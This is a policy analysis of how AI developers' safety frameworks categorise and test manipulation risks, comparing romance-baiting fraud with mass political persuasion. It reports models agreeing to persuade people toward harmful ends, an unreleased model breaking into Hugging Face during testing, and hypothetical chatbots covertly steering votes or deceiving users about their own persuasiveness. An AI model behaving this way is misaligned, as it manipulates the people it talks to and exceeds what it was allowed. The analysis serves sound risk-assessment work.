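Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, because sending real ones to outside companies would have been unethical. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money. Three specialists in these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

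| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper gives the detection rate for romance-baiting as zero, because every flag was for the wrong reason. One tool classified an affectionate remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did well on the tax scams, so it can recognise fraud when messages contain threats and urgent demands. But in the early stages of romance-baiting, each message is something a kind friend might write. The other two tools look mainly for abusive language and missed every kind of scam.

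A flag raised for the wrong reason can still lead a human reviewer to a scam, but OpenAI's tool is less promising for this purpose than its counts suggest. It flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues and only one ordinary chat. Length alone might explain the difference if the ordinary chats were shorter, because a week-long dialogue contains at least 210 messages, any of which can set off a false alarm. Ordinary chats are also far more common than scams. If one conversation in 1,000 were romance-baiting, reviewers would open about 21 innocent conversations for each scam they found and would still miss 81% of the scams.

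Gressel and colleagues recommend software that monitors whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. But in a scam compound, the talk of investments may come from a senior operator who does not use the model. A developer might do better by looking across conversations. One account that asks for affectionate replies to 40 different people, under the same invented life story, is suspicious even if every reply is harmless. The researchers also suggest that users ask a suspected machine to do something that humans do better, such as certain counting tasks, though this kind of advice goes out of date as models improve.

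### How often models agree to persuade

FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval tests whether a model will try to persuade a simulated user of a claim when asked. The topics range from trivial preferences to terrorist recruitment. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Models that refused to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

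A February 2026 update found that the companies' models had changed in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost no persuasion on the clearly harmful topics. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, requests that models had almost never refused before. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to persuade on the clearly harmful topics about 90% of the time, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still agreed 75% of the time after two sentences were removed from the prompt, one of which described the exercise as research.

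Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on the reasoning setting, falling from about 90% to about 25% when the model reasoned more before answering. The other two models stayed near zero either way. Google DeepMind ran its manipulation tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses extended reasoning. That may be the right choice for measuring a model's maximum capability, but a developer that measured refusals only in such a mode could miss the setting where the model complies most.

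Outside testers hired by Google DeepMind had reached more reassuring results on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. They sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. Both results could be right if the model usually behaved well but was particularly weak on requests to persuade a third person, since an average over so many varied prompts could easily hide that weakness.

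Kowal and colleagues show that models can refuse nearly all requests on extreme topics, but they don't show that this would stop fraud or election campaigns. A worker in a romance-baiting scam asks for a friendly message, and a campaign asks for an argument about taxes. A model that refused all such requests would be of little use to honest people, who ask for the same things.

### Testing before release or monitoring after it

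In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says that many risks of harmful manipulation are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. It sets three capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. Its example of harmful manipulation is influence operations, not fraud.

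The case for relying on monitoring after release is fairly strong for influence operations. The size of the audience matters more than the quality of the text, and a test before release can't measure how many people an operation will reach. An operation also needs many posts and accounts over weeks or months, which gives investigators time to notice it. OpenAI has found several while their audiences were still small. But monitoring can come too late if an operation starts shortly before a vote, and banning an account does not stop the operation behind it. The operation against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. Monitoring by the developer also doesn't protect the public if the developer itself uses the model to manipulate people.

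The argument is much weaker for fraud. By the time a developer notices a pattern, some victims have already paid, and they seldom get the money back. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tested would not have detected the fraud any sooner. Monitoring is still useful, since it exposed the fake dating agency that targeted young Indonesians, but it can't replace a test of how well a new model maintains a false identity, or how much cheaper it makes each conversation.

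Compliance with harmful requests is worth testing before release for both hazards. It is a property of the model, so a developer can measure it without human participants and reduce it with further training. Such a test would catch a fault like Gemini 3 Pro's near-total compliance before the public had access. The safeguards need testing too. The Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on how well Google's misuse safeguards cover cyberattacks and weapons and how well they resist attempts to get around them, but it has no such section for manipulation.

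Developers can choose between testing and monitoring only if they run the model on their own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without the company monitoring them, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and keep it after the company withdraws it. Tests before release are therefore the company's last chance to find a problem and decide not to publish.

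## Deciding whether one manipulation category can cover both

A category in a safety framework works well if the dangers in it share a threat model, an evaluation, a threshold and a set of safeguards. The full list of categories should also cover every serious case exactly once.

Targeted deception and mass persuasion have different threat models, thresholds and safeguards, and nobody has shown that one test works for both.

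That doesn't settle the matter, because developers don't hold their other categories to the same standard. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons usually share a category, although growing a virus and building a bomb take very different skills. OpenAI groups them in its Frontier Governance Framework, but builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and tests for biological ones first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for the most severe risks, separates them further by setting thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and treating nuclear and radiological ones only as a subject for research. This is partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

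Putting both dangers in one category does little harm if the developer tests them separately. It becomes a problem when the developer gives the whole category a single score and threshold.

### What "harmful manipulation" covers now

Google sets its critical level at the ability to change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". This suits a chatbot that talks to voters or to a fraud victim, but not a campaign that uses a model to write posts, because the posts' readers never interact with the model. Google describes the wider risk area without this limit, as the misuse of manipulative capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A model that wrote extremely effective propaganda would therefore belong in the risk area but might never reach the only level Google has set there.

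OpenAI's 2026 definition begins broadly, with the "strategic distortion of human behavior", but all its examples are political. The broad wording doesn't exclude fraud, since tricking someone into a payment distorts their behaviour, but an assessor who designed tests from the examples would have no reason to include it.

The broadest definition is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that applies to the most advanced models. It covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The people targeted can be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", groups that include an electorate or a single minister but not a retired person who is tricked out of their savings.

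Fraud might still qualify in two ways. A gang that approaches 100,000 people arguably targets a large population, but the Code doesn't specify whether to count the whole operation or each conversation. The Arup employee might count as a high-stakes decision-maker, although the harms the definition mentions are to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The Code also limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, which would exclude any fraud that an older, cheaper model supports equally well. Companies that sign the Code must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include economic security, so a company could add fraud on its own initiative.

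| Threat model | Google's critical level | OpenAI's definition | EU Code's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | Only where the victim talks to the model | Not among the examples | Only if the victims together count as a large population |
| Executive impersonation | Only where the model itself talks to the employee | Not among the examples | Only if the employee counts as a high-stakes decision-maker |
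| Generated political posts | No, unless reading a post counts as an interaction | Yes | Yes |
| Political persuasion by a chatbot | Yes | Yes, if it is part of a coordinated campaign | Yes |

All three also require harm on a large scale, which the table leaves aside. Two companies could both report that a model had passed its assessment for harmful manipulation, even if one tested only conversations and the other looked only for influence operations. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks and found that people often use the same name for different risks, or different names for the same one.

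### Keeping one category

The argument for a single category is that both hazards involve getting people to believe or do something, and that many real operations mix them. One team can follow the research on both, and an operation that is partly fraud and partly politics won't be missed because each of two teams left it to the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts disinformation, impersonation, phishing and scams in one category, "Persuasion and Manipulation".

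OpenAI (2023) used one category for both targeted deception and population-scale persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It rated persuasion on a single scale and placed its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) in the same category. It said it grouped risks partly for efficiency and partly to keep the list short.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected it to make possible |
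|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | Help for biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns, ordinary scams and spear phishing |
| High | Like someone able to bring about change across a whole country | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interests | Control of states, extraction of secrets and interference in democracy |

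The scale accounted for cost, because OpenAI assumed that a model could produce anything up to its level of persuasiveness for almost nothing. It compared a medium model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". A romance-baiting gang wants that kind of workforce, but under the rules of the time, OpenAI could release a model that still rated medium after safeguards. OpenAI had ranked the threats by how persuasive a model must be to carry them out, so ordinary fraud rated as a lesser danger than election interference and never reached the level that would block a release.

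Lowering the threshold to catch fraud would also have blocked models for being able to write an ordinary opinion article, so no single threshold on the scale works for both hazards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* similarly warns that misinformation may not justify halting a model's development or release as other dangerous capabilities would, so even a common category may need different responses.

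### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, mainly because the framework covers only severe harms and because many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

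OpenAI's new framework sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one for persuasion, and the two hazards do not meet each criterion equally well.

| Criterion | Targeted deception | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Only if many separate frauds count together | Yes, but it runs through later decisions by voters and governments |
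| Measurable: tests can track the danger | Partly, with long and expensive tests on people | Partly, since surveys measure changes in opinion but not reach |
| Severe: the harm meets OpenAI's definition | Probably not | Unclear, because a changed election has no agreed price |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost, or for that attacker | Possibly, if small groups can now run frauds that used to need a large staff | Possibly, if one operator can now hold millions of conversations |
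| Instantaneous or irremediable | Often, because victims seldom recover the money | Often, because an election result usually stands |

Severity is the hardest criterion for fraud to meet. All the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, came to $20.9 billion, about a tenth of $200 billion. Worldwide losses are higher, and many victims never report theirs, but AI would have to add a great deal to them for fraud to meet OpenAI's definition. Mass persuasion is hard to fit under the definition because the definition counts deaths, injuries and money, and a stolen election may involve none of these directly.

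In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the last criterion led to the removal, which he considers a mistake. He argues that society can normally correct a harm that develops slowly, but people who have been persuaded may no longer want to correct it. In his view, no response by society could deal with a model at the old critical level, because the model could convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not especially persuasive.

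No published experiment has shown anything close to such a model. Conversations typically move political opinions by about ten points, and most of the change fades. But developers write these frameworks for models they haven't built yet. OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", which includes capabilities that need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Persuasion fits that description well, so leaving it off the list is harder to defend than declining to set a threshold for it.

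*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions from specialists. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, a maker of tools for countering AI-manipulated content, called OpenAI's decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models approached them. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the decision reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

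The researcher's point about testing, like OpenAI's later case for monitoring, is stronger for mass persuasion than for fraud. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, raised a different concern, that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children and people who know little about AI, as well as to people in authoritarian states. Restrictions on campaigning would not help a lonely person who is talking to a fraudster.

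OpenAI's explanation of the change shows how fraud can be overlooked in a shared category. In 2023 the company named scams and spear phishing as uses of a moderately persuasive model. In 2025 the measures it listed in place of the category dealt mainly with political manipulation, influence operations and labels for AI-generated content. Social engineering remained only in a research category called "long-range autonomy", as something a model might do during a cyberattack it carried out without human direction. OpenAI still bans scammers when it finds them, but the change left it without a category that committed it to testing new models for fraud before release.

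Regulation later brought manipulation back as a risk category. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the EU Code made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final version lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and weapons. To comply with the Code, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework but did not set risk levels for it.

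The Preparedness Framework may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 for cybersecurity reasons. An unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level.

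### Using two categories

Slattery and colleagues already separate the two hazards in the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One category covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and another covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. With separate categories, a developer could set a threshold for fraud without blocking every model that writes a good opinion article, and could drop or redesign one category without affecting the other.

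People outside the field seem to draw a similar line. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) lists AI harms drawn from Reddit comments, with one category for political disinformation and propaganda and another for financial fraud, scams and impersonation. But it also has a category for deepfakes, which overlaps with MIT's categories for both fraud and false information, since a faked voice can serve either purpose.

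The MIT categories are also too broad to use as they stand. The influence category includes surveillance and censorship, and the fraud category includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual images. Slattery and colleagues designed the categories to organise existing lists of risks, which doesn't require the same test to apply to everything in a category.

The category names also overlap, because "at scale" describes the size of the audience and "fraud" describes the purpose, so an operation can be both. A developer that adopted this division would need one rule for sorting cases, and the best candidate is what the victims stand to lose. A case belongs under fraud if they stand to lose their money, their private information or access to their systems, however many people see the message. It belongs under influence if they stand to lose a fair vote or an honest public decision, even if the attacker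 approaches only one person.

Persuasion also falls under a third category, "dangerous capabilities", which is one of the 24 risks in the MIT scheme. It covers deception and political strategy as well as persuasion, whether a person misuses them or the model causes harm without anyone intending it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate all 24 risks, and the experts rated this one the most severe, tied with competition between developers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it overlaps with some of the others. That is tolerable in a survey, but a developer who added up scores from all three categories would count some cases twice.

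The European Partnership for Democracy considers the EU Code's wording too vague to protect elections. It proposes a new category for civic discourse and electoral processes, modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. It would also add disinformation, targeted political advertising, and influence operations using deepfakes or synthetic voices as subcategories of harmful manipulation. The proposal would draw attention to vote suppression and forged election records, which a test of persuasion can easily miss. But the same synthetic-voice campaign would fall into both categories unless the Code specified which one took priority, and the classification of fraud would not change.

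### Moving fraud elsewhere

A developer could instead limit the harmful manipulation category to politics and treat fraud as a form of cyber offence. Phishing is often the first step in breaking into a company. Cybersecurity teams also already study attackers' costs at each stage of an attack, which is the best way to assess fraud too.

This works for phishing and for impersonation meant to obtain a password, but it works badly for other frauds. OpenAI and the EU Code both define cyber offence as help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Neither romance-baiting nor the Arup fraud required breaking into a computer system. A model could fail every hacking test and still be very good at keeping a victim in love. Slattery and colleagues also separate cyberattacks from fraud.

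Another option is to leave fraud to ordinary misuse policy, meaning terms of service, account bans and cooperation with banks and the police. These safeguards already exist, and most individual losses are far below what the frameworks call severe. OpenAI does roughly this now. The weakness of this approach is that nobody has to test a new model for fraud before release or decide how much additional loss would be too much.

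The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave each of the 24 risks, including fraud, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. They could count a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Because every risk received such a high probability, the result is weak evidence about fraud in particular. The high probabilities may partly reflect the difficulty of assigning very small probabilities to vividly described disasters.

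OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be theft if a person did it. A model that cheated someone unprompted could therefore count as loss of control, while the same act on a criminal's instructions would fall under misuse policy. The distinction makes sense for safeguards, because monitoring a criminal's account won't stop a model that acts without instructions. But the skill of deceiving the victim is the same in both cases, so the teams responsible for misuse and loss of control would need the results of the same fraud test.

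### One category with separate tests

The remaining option is to keep one category for reporting and responsibility, but to give each main threat its own test and threshold. An assessor could start with four subtypes:

- deceiving someone over a long private relationship,
- impersonating a real person,
- persuading a large audience, and
- manipulating a single powerful decision-maker.

A single manipulation category with subtypes keeps mixed cases in one place and still allows a low threshold for fraud. But developers may define the subtypes without testing each one. Google DeepMind tested manipulation in three domains without including anything like a romance fraud. A developer could run the easiest test, pass it, and report a good result for the whole category.

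If one category covers both deception and persuasion, the published results should mark any untested subtype as untested, and the category should trigger an alert if any one subtype does. Averaging the scores can hide a high one. If the alert threshold is 20 points and a model scores 30 on deception and 4 on persuasion, the average is 17 and nobody investigates the fraud risk.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. If k independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

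1 − 0.95ᵏ

With four tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the developer would have to limit each test's chance to about 1.3%, and each test would need roughly 50% more participants to detect a real danger as reliably. But a false alarm leads only to closer assessment, so accepting a few more of them may be cheaper than enlarging every test.

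A developer could run the most expensive tests, such as those involving a week-long relationship, less often than the others. It could use simulated conversations in between, with a lower alert threshold to compensate for the longer gap. It would have to publish each test's date so that readers could see whether a result applied to the current model or to one from a year earlier.

The developer should assess skills separately from harms to avoid counting a case twice. Several subtypes can use the same voice-cloning test, but the developer should count the estimated damage from each case under only one subtype, chosen by what the victims stand to lose.

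### Four hard cases

OpenAI's definition covers the 2024 New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden as election interference, and the EU's definition covers it if up to 20,000 voters count as a large population. Google's critical level does not seem to fit, because the voters heard a recording and did not interact with a model. Google also recommends only moderately strict protection against the theft of a manipulative model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have ways of defending itself, but a fake call shortly before a vote leaves little time for society to respond.

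This case required imitating a known voice, as executive impersonation does. If a developer moved fraud to its cybersecurity team, its best test for this case could move too. If the developer instead kept separate tests under one heading, the impersonation test would measure how many people believed the voice, and the developer would count any lost votes as harm to an election.

A fraudster could use AI to fake a video of a celebrity recommending an investment and show the advert to millions of people. The audience would be as large as a political campaign's, but the harm would be stolen savings. The EU definition could cover this case, since deceiving a large population need not have a political purpose. OpenAI's examples don't mention anything similar. The advert itself would not fall under Google's critical level, but a chatbot that later persuaded interested viewers to pay might.

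For a fraudulent video imitating a celebrity, as for other frauds, the average change in attitudes would be a poor measure. The assessor needs to estimate how many people would see the video, what share of them would respond, and what share of those would pay. Ordinary misuse policy is best suited to cases like this, because a model can refuse to imitate a named celebrity and an advertising platform can remove the video without knowing which model produced it.

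**Sustained private pressure on one official.** Someone uses a model to pose as a trusted friend or expert and works on a single official for months to change a decision. The EU Code includes high-stakes decision-makers, so it covers this case most clearly. OpenAI's examples concern public opinion and democratic processes, and whether they include one official's private correspondence is debatable. In the MIT scheme the method looks like targeted manipulation, while the aim looks like political influence. (If the pressure consisted of threats, El-Sayed and colleagues would call it coercion, so a test of persuasion would not be enough.)

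Neither the number of victims nor the average shift in opinion is a useful threshold here. If deceiving one official had a 1% chance of changing a decision, and that change would cost the public $10 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million. Researchers could hardly deceive serving officials to estimate that chance, but they could ask former officials to decide a fictional case over several weeks, with human and AI advisers, and give some of the advisers a hidden goal.

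**Companion chatbots that steer votes.** People may talk to a companion chatbot every day and come to see it as a friend. If the chatbot slipped in remarks favouring one candidate, it would combine the long private relationship of romance-baiting with the reach of a national campaign. The EU definition suits this case because it emphasises repeated exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Google's critical level also fits the conversation. In the MIT scheme, the case could fall under influence at scale or under overreliance on AI, which includes malicious actors exploiting users' trust.

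The best test would have people talk with a chatbot for several weeks, as in fraud research, and then ask them about voting, as in political research. But the result would not show who was steering them. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use released or stolen models, and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against its own staff for now. Those measures would not help if the chatbot's owner ordered it to be slanted. A slant that arose by accident in training might not count as "strategic" distortion under the EU or OpenAI definition.

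| Case | One category, one test | Two categories | One category, separate tests | Fraud moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall | Included, but a test of conversation misses it | Influence, though the voice test may sit under fraud | Impersonation test; harm counted as lost votes | Stays, but may lose its voice test |
| Celebrity investment adverts | Included, but average opinion is the wrong measure | Fraud, if purpose decides | Large-audience test, with payments as the outcome | Misuse policy can work; hacking tests miss it |
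| Pressure on one official | Included, but an average hides it | Influence, if purpose decides; otherwise unclear | Decision-maker test | Stays, but may lose the test of long relationships |
| Companion chatbot steering votes | Included, but a short test misses the relationship | Influence, with an overlap with overreliance | Long-relationship test, with votes as the outcome | Stays, but may lose the test of long relationships |

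Separate tests within one category handle these cases best, because assessing each case requires testing for a skill associated with one hazard and using a measure of harm from the other. Two categories would work almost as well if the developer sorted cases by purpose and the teams shared test results. A single score for everything works worst, even though it appears to cover every case.

None of the four options deals properly with an owner who deliberately slants a chatbot, since the same company would choose the category, run the test and decide what to publish. Outside auditors would need access to the version the public uses, including its hidden instructions, and would need to repeat the test during the election campaign.
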